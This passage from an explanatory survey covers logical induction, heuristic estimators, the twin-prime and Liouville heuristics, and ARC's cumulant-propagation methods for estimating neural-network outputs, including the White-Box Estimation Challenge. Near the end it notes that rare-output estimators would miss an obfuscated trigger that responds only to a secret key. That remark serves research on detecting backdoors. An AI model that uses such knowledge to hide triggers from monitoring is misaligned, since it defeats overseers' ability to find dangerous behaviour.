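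Suppose instead that the price fell below 8 cents on infinitely many days. Then a trader could exploit the market by starting to buy when the price is below 9 cents and buying more as it falls, reaching its full amount at 8 cents. The trader never holds more than one share in total across sentences it doesn't yet know to be settled, so it often has to wait for the prover before it can buy again.

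The trader chooses its purchases by a fast selection rule, so by assumption about a tenth of its shares eventually pay $1. It pays at most 9 cents per share, so after 1,000 shares it has spent at most $90 and can expect to collect about $100. Its profit grows without limit, and its losses stay bounded because it holds at most one unresolved share at a time and the fraction of winning shares converges to 1/10. If the price rose above 12 cents infinitely often, a trader that sells at 11 cents or more would profit in the same way.

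The 10-cent price depends on there being no fast rule that can pick out digits with a 30% chance of being a 7. If there were such a rule, a trader using it would buy the sentences saying those digits are 7s until their price was close to 30 cents.

In the proof, it doesn't matter how long the trader has to wait. No physical computer could work out digit number A(4), so in practice the trader would buy its first share in that sentence and the bet would never be settled.

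### No guarantee on any given day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market remains a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price on day 23 to zero. The criterion therefore doesn't restrict the prices during the first billion days.

A particular algorithm might still come with an error rate, but no computable rate can cover all sentences. Such a rate would take any sentence and any tolerance, and give a day after which the price must stay within that tolerance of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that is too low after the deadline for some tolerance. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would give a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists. This argument leaves open whether useful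 rates exist for narrower classes, such as programs with a known time limit.

The known algorithm is also too slow to be practical. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, it has about 10⁴⁰ possible price lists to search, and a million combinations of true and false to check for each. Useful traders also start late, because trader k starts on day k. If the list orders programs by length, a 100-bit program, about the length of a 12-letter word, starts around day 10³⁰.

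Because of these computing demands, a prediction made at an "early" step can still take a long time. *Inductive Coherence* notes that n in its guarantee counts the algorithm's steps, not its running time, and that a single step can take exponential time or more. The predictor saves time only when the target computation would take even longer. A month-long climate simulation would finish far sooner than the prediction.

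Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but whose basic idea, weighting many predictors by their record and simplicity, is common in statistics. They also note that their algorithm can't focus its computation on a particular question someone cares about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and no effective estimates of how much computation a given task needs. Choosing a predictor under a fixed computing budget would require such bounds and estimates.

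### Replies and successors

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction leaves out much of the structure of mathematical language. It treats "17 has this property" and "some number has this property" as unrelated until the prover connects them. They also object that it depends on a fixed set of axioms without explaining why those axioms deserve trust, and that it is hard to extend beyond formal logic. In their alternative market, the owner of a share in "some number has this property" may exchange it for a share in "one of these numbers has it", for any finite list the owner chooses. For "every number has this property", the opponent chooses the list. This matters for claims about infinitely many inputs, such as whether a program ever prints 1. An ordinary prediction market works for one run with a known time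 limit, because everyone knows when the answer will arrive.

Other researchers want to use the probabilities to make decisions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers a program that reads another program's code and must decide whether to cooperate before proving what the other will do. Levine cites logical induction as one way to give the program a degree of confidence. But Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, argue that choosing the action with the highest expected value under a logical inductor fails, because doing so requires probabilities for what would happen if the program chose differently.

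Their own theory drops the probabilities for all sentences and asks only for good choices. In each round an agent picks an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It has access to a list of hypotheses, which are fast programs that each recommend an option and forecast its reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the limit, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
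- If a hypothesis forecasts more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing its recommendations, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the forecasts in those tests must grow without limit.

One example is again a bet on π. In round t, one option pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π, and the other pays a known amount x. A hypothesis that always takes x and forecasts x is never wrong, so the agent can reject it only finitely often and must come to estimate at least x. Another hypothesis always takes the digit and forecasts 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable to the agent, this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average, which beats its forecasts, so the agent must also come to estimate at least 0.49. The same argument works for any forecast below 1/2. To earn what it estimates, the agent has to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known amount when x is above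 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. No computer can calculate more than the first three Ackermann digits, but the record calculation of π, to 314 trillion decimal digits, contains the answers for the first 49 rounds of this bet.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it forecasts, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n.

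Because wealth never goes below zero, the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards in total by no more than the sum of the allowances. Over the first million rounds the allowances add up to about 24, so the average overestimate is at most 0.000024 per round. This guarantee is weak on its own, since an agent that always estimates 0 also meets it. The second condition is harder to meet, and it sets no limit on how many rounds the agent may take to meet it.

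The auction takes only slightly longer than the time limit for the hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The logical induction algorithm, by contrast, searches through whole lists of prices. However, the agent's estimates for logically related bets may be inconsistent with each other, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger condition could ensure consistency.

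"Logical Induction" also states that no theory can give practical odds on a single conjecture, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The paper's agent learns to bet 50–50 on distant binary digits of π after enough rounds, but it may start with any odds. Mathematicians who want odds on a particular conjecture use heuristic estimates instead.

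## Estimating mathematical quantities by assuming independence

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Counting exactly how many there are below a trillion requires searching through a trillion numbers, but a short calculation predicts the count to within 14 parts in a million.

### Counting twin primes

The density of primes near x is about 1/ln x, but nobody can derive from this how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If we treat the two events as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1/ln²x, and adding this up over all x below 10¹² gives an estimate of 1.417 billion pairs.

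We can then correct for the connections we know about. If x is odd, so is x + 2. Independence gives a 1/4 chance that neither number is even, but the true share is 1/2, so we multiply by 2. For divisibility by 3, independence gives (2/3)², or 4/9. In fact both numbers avoid multiples of 3 only when x leaves remainder 2, which happens a third of the time, so we multiply by 3/4. For any prime p above 2, the factor is

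(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

This is 15/16 for 5, 35/36 for 7, and gets closer to 1 for larger primes. The running product starts 2, 1.5, 1.41, 1.37 and approaches 1.3203. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that the estimate needs no further correction for large x.

| Estimate for x below 10¹² | Twin prime pairs | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence only | 1.417 billion | 24% too low |
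| Corrected for all small primes | 1,870,559,867 | 0.0014% too low |
| Exact count | 1,870,585,220 | |

The exact figure comes from Thomas Nicely, who published counts up to 10¹⁴ in 1995. The corrected estimate differs from it by 25,353. If twin primes occurred independently at random, the count would have a standard deviation of about 43,000, so chance alone would produce an error of about this size.

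*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) distinguishes errors due to chance from the more serious error of overlooking a connection. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the expected number of twin pairs is roughly one, or 1.6 after the correction. There are four, which had about a 7% chance and is ordinary bad luck. For pairs x and x + 1, plain independence again predicts 1.417 billion pairs of primes, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for chance, but not for the possibility that we have overlooked a connection like this.

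Assuming independence also gives probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many such pairs. Proving it is much harder, because a proof has to rule out every connection the assumption overlooks. In September 2026 the best proved result was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. OpenAI's GPT-6 found this bound, as 新智元 reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026).

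### Heuristic estimators

Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the default step the *presumption of independence*. If we know of no connection between X and Y, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. They ask for a general algorithm for applying this presumption, which they call a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It is like a proof checker, except that it always gives an answer and a new argument can change that answer. For twin primes, the arguments would be the prime number theorem and one observation for each small prime.

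The same approach can estimate the probability that the answer to a single question is yes. For example, SHA-256 is a standard program that scrambles data into 256 bits, and we can ask whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. Nobody could ever run the program on all 2²⁵⁶ inputs. But if each input has an independent 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

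The simplest estimator treats every step of a computation as independent of the others. Take three coin flips a, b and c, and a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of "a and c" and "b and c" is true. Each is true a quarter of the time, so independence gives 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/8. The true chance is 1/4, because both depend on c. A good estimator would let an argument point this out and would then adjust. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that it should have:

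- It estimates a constant correctly.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y (*linearity*).
- Any proof that X is at least 0 can serve as an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it (*respect for proofs*).
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
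- It presumes independence where no argument shows a connection.

They know of no estimator with all six, and the fourth and sixth don't yet have exact definitions. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows that a fast algorithm can have both linearity and respect for proofs when estimating how often a circuit outputs 1. But the estimates are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a natural refinement of the algorithm gives an estimate of 1/2 for each of three circuits about which nothing is known. Adding facts about a fourth circuit that would hold whatever the first three were changes those estimates to 14/25.

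The estimates can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Neyman proves that no fast algorithm can have linearity, respect for proofs and estimates between 0 and 1 unless P = PP, which would mean that fast algorithms exist for counting the solutions of logical formulas.

The proof uses a circuit that checks k conditions, each of which rules out one of the eight settings of three yes-or-no variables. The input specifies the variables' values and a formula, which determines the settings the conditions rule out. A short proof shows that a random input passes with probability (7/8)ᵏ. Other short proofs show that the circuit outputs 0 whenever a particular condition fails. By linearity, the estimates for those failing inputs must average 0, so if none can be negative, each is exactly 0. The estimates for passing inputs can't exceed 1, and the average over all inputs must be (7/8)ᵏ, so each passing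 input must get exactly 1. The estimator therefore gives the circuit's exact output on every input and, by linearity, the exact number of solutions of any particular formula.

So a fast estimator with the first two properties will sometimes report a probability such as −5%, which cannot be calibrated. (Cumulant propagation, a method for estimating the average output of neural networks, can have the same flaw.)

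Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A is 1 while B and C are both −1, and an estimator without this information estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1, further from the true sum of −1. According to Christiano and colleagues, someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

### Unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit should count as 4.5, which gives an estimate of 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and after all twenty calculations the estimate reaches the true value, 78. At the start, the best guess about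 any later estimate is still 90, because anyone who expected the estimate to rise should have raised it already.

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The first formal version, *iterated estimation*, applies to any smaller set Π′ taken from Π:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The second, *error orthogonality*, says that the estimator expects no correlation between its error on Y and an estimate of any quantity X that uses only arguments from Π:

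G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, where Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π.

Both conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, which is a problem because an algorithm might satisfy the first simply by recognising questions of this form and giving the required answer. The conditions also don't specify what the estimate should be for any simple quantity.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a true average over some distribution of problems. Iterated estimation then requires that errors average to zero, and error orthogonality, in its main case, requires that errors be uncorrelated with the estimates. A calibrated forecaster meets both requirements but, as with multiaccuracy, meeting them doesn't guarantee calibration. For example, suppose a forecaster says 20%, 50% and 80% equally often, and the events happen 30%, 30% and 90% of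 the time. The errors of +10, −20 and +10 points average to zero and are uncorrelated with the forecasts.

Even these weaker conditions are hard to meet when an estimator has to combine several arguments. One test problem is the average product of n correlated, normally distributed variables with mean zero. This average equals a sum over all ways of pairing up the variables, with 3 terms for 4 variables and about 655 million for 20. A fast estimate can add up a well-organised portion of the terms. The best weighted combination of two such estimates depends on how many terms they share, and Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared terms is as hard as counting the solutions of logical formulas. Random sampling gives an approximate count, but it can take extremely long if the two estimates share almost all their terms.

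The other test problem is estimating the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To compute the permanent, we choose one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all such choices. We can estimate it separately from the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. The statistically best weighted sum of these three estimates is sometimes negative even when the grid has no negative entries and the permanent therefore can't be negative. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate avoids this, but the errors no longer average zero.

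The choice of distribution is also arbitrary. This is the reference class problem again, since a single conjecture doesn't determine a reference class. The paper rejects the approach based on averages and leaves open how to formalise the principle.

### When independence fails

By Fermat's last theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for any whole number n above 2. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues estimated the chance of a solution by assuming independence. They got 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all larger n together. For n = 3 they got 100%, which is wrong.

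The expected number of solutions for cubes grows very slowly, reaching only about three with a and b up to a million, so the chance of finding none that far was still about 5%. But the solutions are not independent. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Accounting for this dependence reduces the probability that a solution exists from 1, the value under independence, to 0.

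For a similar equation, assuming independence gives a better prediction than Leonhard Euler's conjecture. In 1769 Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, though very rare ones, and Noam Elkies found one in 1988. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The independence assumption also fails, more subtly, for the primes themselves. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed a model in which each number n is prime with an independent probability of 1/ln n. In this model, once N is large enough, every interval of length (ln N)³ near N contains close to the expected number of primes. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this is not true of the actual primes. For any fixed k > 1, some intervals of length (ln N)^k near arbitrarily large N contain more primes than expected by a fixed percentage, and others contain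 fewer by a fixed percentage.

This happens because divisibility by different primes isn't quite independent within a short interval. If we multiply together the chances that a number is not divisible by each prime up to a million, we get 4.06%. Below a trillion, the only numbers not divisible by any of these primes are 1 and the primes above a million, and they actually make up 3.76% of the numbers in that range.

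Let Q be the product of all primes up to a million, a number with more than 430,000 digits. A number r places after a multiple of Q is divisible by one of these primes exactly when r is. So the trillion numbers after each multiple of Q have the same shortage of candidates, and on average they contain about 7.5% fewer primes than Cramér's model predicts. For longer intervals, the discrepancy shrinks and changes sign, which produces the surpluses.

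Such intervals are extremely rare. Atle Selberg showed in 1943 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, almost all intervals somewhat longer than (ln N)² contain about the expected number of primes. The model is therefore reliable for a typical interval, but anyone who knows about Q can find intervals where it errs in a known direction. Christiano and colleagues note that mathematicians trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions and decide informally which questions those are.

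This makes it hard to say how often heuristic arguments are right. From a sample of the 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. But that figure doesn't measure how often such arguments are correct or how well calibrated they are.

### The no-coincidence principle

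Each of the failures above has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed more generally that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there should be some way to understand why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which never send two inputs to the same output. It considers circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits in which no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,000 such outputs, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have this property for an obvious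 reason, such as one that flips every bit.

The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts every circuit with the property when given the right short hint, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever short hint it is given. With 100% in place of 99%, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The conjecture is unproved, and the Alignment Research Center suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, a follow-up post, shows that under one extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

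The principle doesn't cover every surprise. Hilton, a co-author of the 2024 paper, points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance, around ten will occur for no reason. A more basic objection is that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so a pattern might hold without any reason short enough to write down. Defenders answer that a reason doesn't have to be a proof. Even if they are right, the principle implies only that an explanation exists, and a forecaster may need the estimate long before anyone finds the explanation.

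### The Liouville function

The *Liouville function* λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses the average of λ(n) over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, to compare sampling with a mechanistic estimate.

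Suppose we compute λ for 1,000 of these numbers and the values add up to 40. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimate assumes that each remaining value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever the others are, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets almost zero. If the assumption is right, the true average is typically about 1/32,768 away from zero. Sampling would need about a billion values to get that close.

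If the values of λ were independent, their running total would behave like a random walk, typically about √x from zero after x steps. At a million the total is −530, and √x is 1,000. Mathematicians have known since the 1890s that the average tends to zero, which is equivalent to the prime number theorem. The stronger claim that the total grows no faster than x to any power above 1/2 is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and that the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. The heuristic was therefore right about the growth rate, although this form of the result gives no numerical bound for a particular x.

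The Alignment Research Center writes that the lack of correlation between values would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. That is too strong, because the hypothesis limits only the total. The values are not independent, since doubling a number adds one prime factor and so λ(2n) is always −λ(n). The total also tends to be negative. It is never positive from x = 2 until x = 906,150,257, and a random walk would go that long without becoming positive only about once in 38,000 attempts. This bias comes from a term of about −0.68√x in the formula for the total, so −685 would have been a better forecast than zero for the first million numbers.

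## Estimating a neural network's average output from its weights

People normally estimate a neural network's average output by Monte Carlo sampling. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published a mechanistic method that estimates the average from the weights alone, without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its accuracy with that of sampling.

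The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest designs. Each has L hidden layers of n neurons, where n is the width. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all n values from the previous layer and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A final set of weighted sums gives n outputs. The weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. The inputs are n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

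The task is to estimate each output's average over all inputs, given the weights of one particular network. These averages differ from 0. Averaging over networks as well would make the problem trivial, because the last layer's weights are equally likely to be positive or negative and the answer would be 0.

Sampling is the baseline to beat. One run takes about 2n² operations per layer, and the mean squared error after N runs is the variance of a single output divided by N.

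### Following a distribution through the layers

Suppose the weighted sum that enters a neuron's ReLU is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The neuron's average output is then

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. In the first hidden layer this is exact, because a weighted sum of independent normal numbers is normal. If a neuron's squared weights add up to 1, then μ = 0 and σ = 1, so its average output is φ(0), or 0.399. The variance of its output is 1/2 − 0.399², or 0.341.

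In later layers the sums are no longer exactly normal, but in a wide network they are close to normal because each adds up many small contributions. The simplest method, *mean propagation*, carries forward each neuron's mean and a single average variance for the layer, then applies the formula again as if the neurons were uncorrelated.

Mean propagation ignores correlations between neurons, which can bias its estimate even in a tiny network. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) from a single input x, and a third subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU. The difference is x, so the third neuron's true average output is 0.399. Mean propagation gives the difference a variance of 2 × 0.341, or 0.682, and estimates the average as 0.329, which is 17% too low. The first two neurons are never active together, so their outputs are negatively correlated and the difference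 varies more than mean propagation calculates.

*Covariance propagation* also tracks the covariance of each pair of neurons. It approximates the covariance of two ReLU outputs by multiplying the covariance of their inputs by each input's probability of being positive. In the example this gives −1 × 1/2 × 1/2, or −0.25. The variance of the difference rises to 1.182 and the estimate rises to 0.434, which is now 9% too high. The true covariance, −0.159, would have given the right answer.

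The approximation keeps only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. It works poorly here because the two inputs are exact opposites. But in a random network of width 256, the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√256, or 1/16, so the omitted higher powers are small.

Means and covariances are the first two orders of a family of statistics called *cumulants*. Those of order three measure skewness and its analogue for groups of two or three neurons. All cumulants above order two are zero for a normal distribution, so they act as a list of corrections to the bell curve. *Cumulant propagation*, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022 along with the presumption of independence, chooses a maximum order K and repeats two steps for each layer:

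1. Compute the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer's outputs. This step is exact, apart from errors already made.
2. Compute the cumulants after the ReLU. The method expands the ReLU as a series of polynomials suited to the normal distribution, and drops the later terms.

The first-order cumulants of the last layer are the estimated averages.

Wu and colleagues show that the mean squared error can shrink like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows, but a plain version of the method doesn't achieve this. A neuron's covariance with itself stays the same size as the network widens, so dropping the later terms of its series leaves an error that never shrinks. They therefore calculate terms with repeated neurons separately and, for odd K, also track one number that summarises order K + 1. When they removed both changes, the error stopped falling with width.

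Higher orders take more computation. At width 256 there are 16.8 million third-order combinations of neurons, and the matrix multiplications in a layer increase the computation by another factor of 256. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues store the cumulants in a compressed form, which removes this last factor without changing the answer.

### Comparison with sampling

For networks of a fixed depth, sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach the same error with on the order of n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer, when ε² is at most about 1/n². Their proof applies to networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU.

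The Alignment Research Center also tested ReLU networks of width 256 in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, because the constants matter at realistic widths. It ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000, and with four by a factor of 10 to 100. Some estimates for four-layer networks matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sample inputs more evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

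With eight hidden layers, cumulant propagation fell behind sampling once K reached 4. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth, but cumulant propagation accumulates approximation errors from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of cumulant propagation is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their tests roughly followed this pattern for deep networks. A higher order therefore helps when the network is much wider than it is deep, but in narrow networks it often made the estimates worse.

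Using fewer operations also doesn't yet reliably save time. On current graphics processors, the method still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but it often lost in deeper ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised. That is plausible, since a small share of the operations, written in plain Python, takes most of the running time.

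### Rare events

To estimate the probability of a rare event, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3.

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this probability is 0.135%. The simplest correction for skewness adds 0.59 percentage points times the skewness, so a mild skewness of 0.2 nearly doubles the probability, to 0.25%. But a skewness of −0.3 gives an estimate of −0.04%, which is impossible. Third-order cumulants therefore matter in the tails, but the terms dropped from the correction can matter there too.

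The test used networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers followed by the threshold. The order-3 estimate took about as many operations as 5,695 samples. An event rarer than about 1 in 5,700 will probably not appear in that many samples, and for such events sampling does worse on average than always answering zero. For events a hundred times rarer, with a probability of about 2 in a million, cumulant propagation's typical error was under 30% of the true probability. It beat the other methods tested until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,700.

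Part of this advantage comes from fitting a distribution instead of counting events. Wu and colleagues also used samples to estimate the mean, variance and skewness of the final input, and then applied the same correction. This did much better than counting, but not as well as cumulant propagation, which estimated the skewness more accurately.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods. Entrants submitted a program that takes the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed number of operations. The score is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the allowed operations used. This fraction has a minimum value so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very few operations. The rules allow any method, including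 sampling, and entrants may use AI models to write the program. AIcrowd bases the final ranking on a private re-run with new networks, so that entrants don't benefit from fitting a program to the public test networks.

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) wrote that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

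| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Layers divided by width | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Operations allowed | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Plain runs this would pay for | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |

The error is conjectured to scale as (L/n)ᴷ. Between the phases, L/n fell by a factor of 8, so the conjectured error at order K = 3 fell by a factor of 512. The budget still allowed about the same number of runs, so sampling became only slightly more accurate.

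Entrants' measurements fit this explanation. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) collects the published methods from the first phase. Many of the strong entries ran the network on sets of inputs constructed to spread very evenly over all directions. Team Puffi found that, on one set of test networks, independent random inputs gave 2.36 times the error of such a construction. The team also built an improved form of cumulant propagation that cut the order-3 error by 77% at layer 32, but its error was still 7.94 times that of evenly spread sampling. In the team's measurements, error grew with depth L as L^2.69 at order 3 and L^4.13 at order 4, close to the conjectured exponents of 3 and 4.

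The two approaches can also be combined. Team Puffi's best entry in the census sampled the whole network and used an analytic estimate of the ninth layer to correct the final answer. This correction reduced the error by about 18%.

In Phase 2 the order reversed, and analytic methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on the combined score, according to *Everything we tried* by the solo entrant 504aldo. The standard order-3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted operations. 504aldo's program, which Claude wrote under the entrant's direction, stored the third-order cumulants more compactly and added a rough substitute for the fourth-order ones. It used a quarter of the permitted operations and had a mean squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for covariance propagation. The program ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September, before the private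 re-run.

For random networks of practical size, neither sampling nor cumulant methods are always better. In tests by Wu and colleagues at width 256, order-4 estimates beat sampling on four-layer networks (L/n = 1/64) but lost to it on eight-layer networks (L/n = 1/32). In the contest, cumulant methods were far ahead of sampling at L/n = 1/64 and behind it at 1/8. The exact crossover also depends on the order K, the compute budget and how efficiently each method uses that budget.

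### Error bars for one network

These error figures are averages over random networks, so a low error doesn't provide a calibrated probability for a given network. Suppose someone estimates that a network exceeds a threshold on 2 inputs in a million. If the estimate is accurate, it is a calibrated forecast for a random input. But someone deciding whether to rely on the network also wants to know how likely the true rate is to be above, say, 1 in 100,000, and the estimate alone doesn't give that probability.

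Sampling a network N times also gives a standard error for that network's average output, calculated from the spread of the samples. This works for both random and trained weights, as long as rare extreme outputs don't dominate the average. Cumulant propagation gives the same number each time, with no estimate of its error.

The average squared error limits how often large errors can occur. At most 1% of cases can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. If the typical error is 30% of the true probability, up to one case in a hundred could be off by roughly three times that probability.

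To get proper intervals, we could take 1,000 random networks of the same shape, find their true averages with very large samples, and record the errors of the weight-based estimate. If 80% of the errors are smaller than some amount, adding and subtracting that amount from the estimate gives intervals that contain the true average for about 80% of new networks drawn in the same way. Wu and colleagues report average errors over a few networks but don't construct such intervals.

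The reference class for these intervals would be random networks of one width and depth, so the intervals would carry no guarantee for a network that someone had trained or deliberately chosen. A wide random network almost never contains two neurons that are exact opposites, like ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), but training can produce such a pair if it helps the network's performance. Covariance propagation would then make the same error as in the tiny example, and an interval based on random networks would be too narrow.

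### Trained networks

In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16, using cumulant propagation to estimate the student's average error. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on random samples. One possible reason is that the errors from random sampling differ in direction at each training step and partly cancel, whereas a mechanistic estimate can err in the same direction every time. Another is that the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights.

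Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and an algorithm that drops everything above order 3 would miss them. The Alignment Research Center suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order terms to track and updating this advice at each training step. It does not yet have such a method for networks used in practice.

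In earlier work, *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested rare-event estimates on trained models. They used small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top choice. For the tokens they chose, the true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found these by running the models on about 4 billion inputs, while each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

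They compared two approaches. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that make the rare token likely, samples them more often, and gives each hit a lower weight to correct for the oversampling. *Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values or output scores, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the rare token would have the highest score.

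Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that lead towards the rare output. If an obfuscated trigger responds only to a secret key, nothing guides the search towards the key, and the method will probably estimate a probability near zero. Activation extrapolation doesn't have to find such inputs, but it assumes that the tail of the distribution continues the pattern of ordinary inputs. It would therefore also fail on a trigger that has no detectable effect when the model runs on ordinary inputs. Both methods also run the model many times, so neither is fully mechanistic.

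### The matching sampling principle

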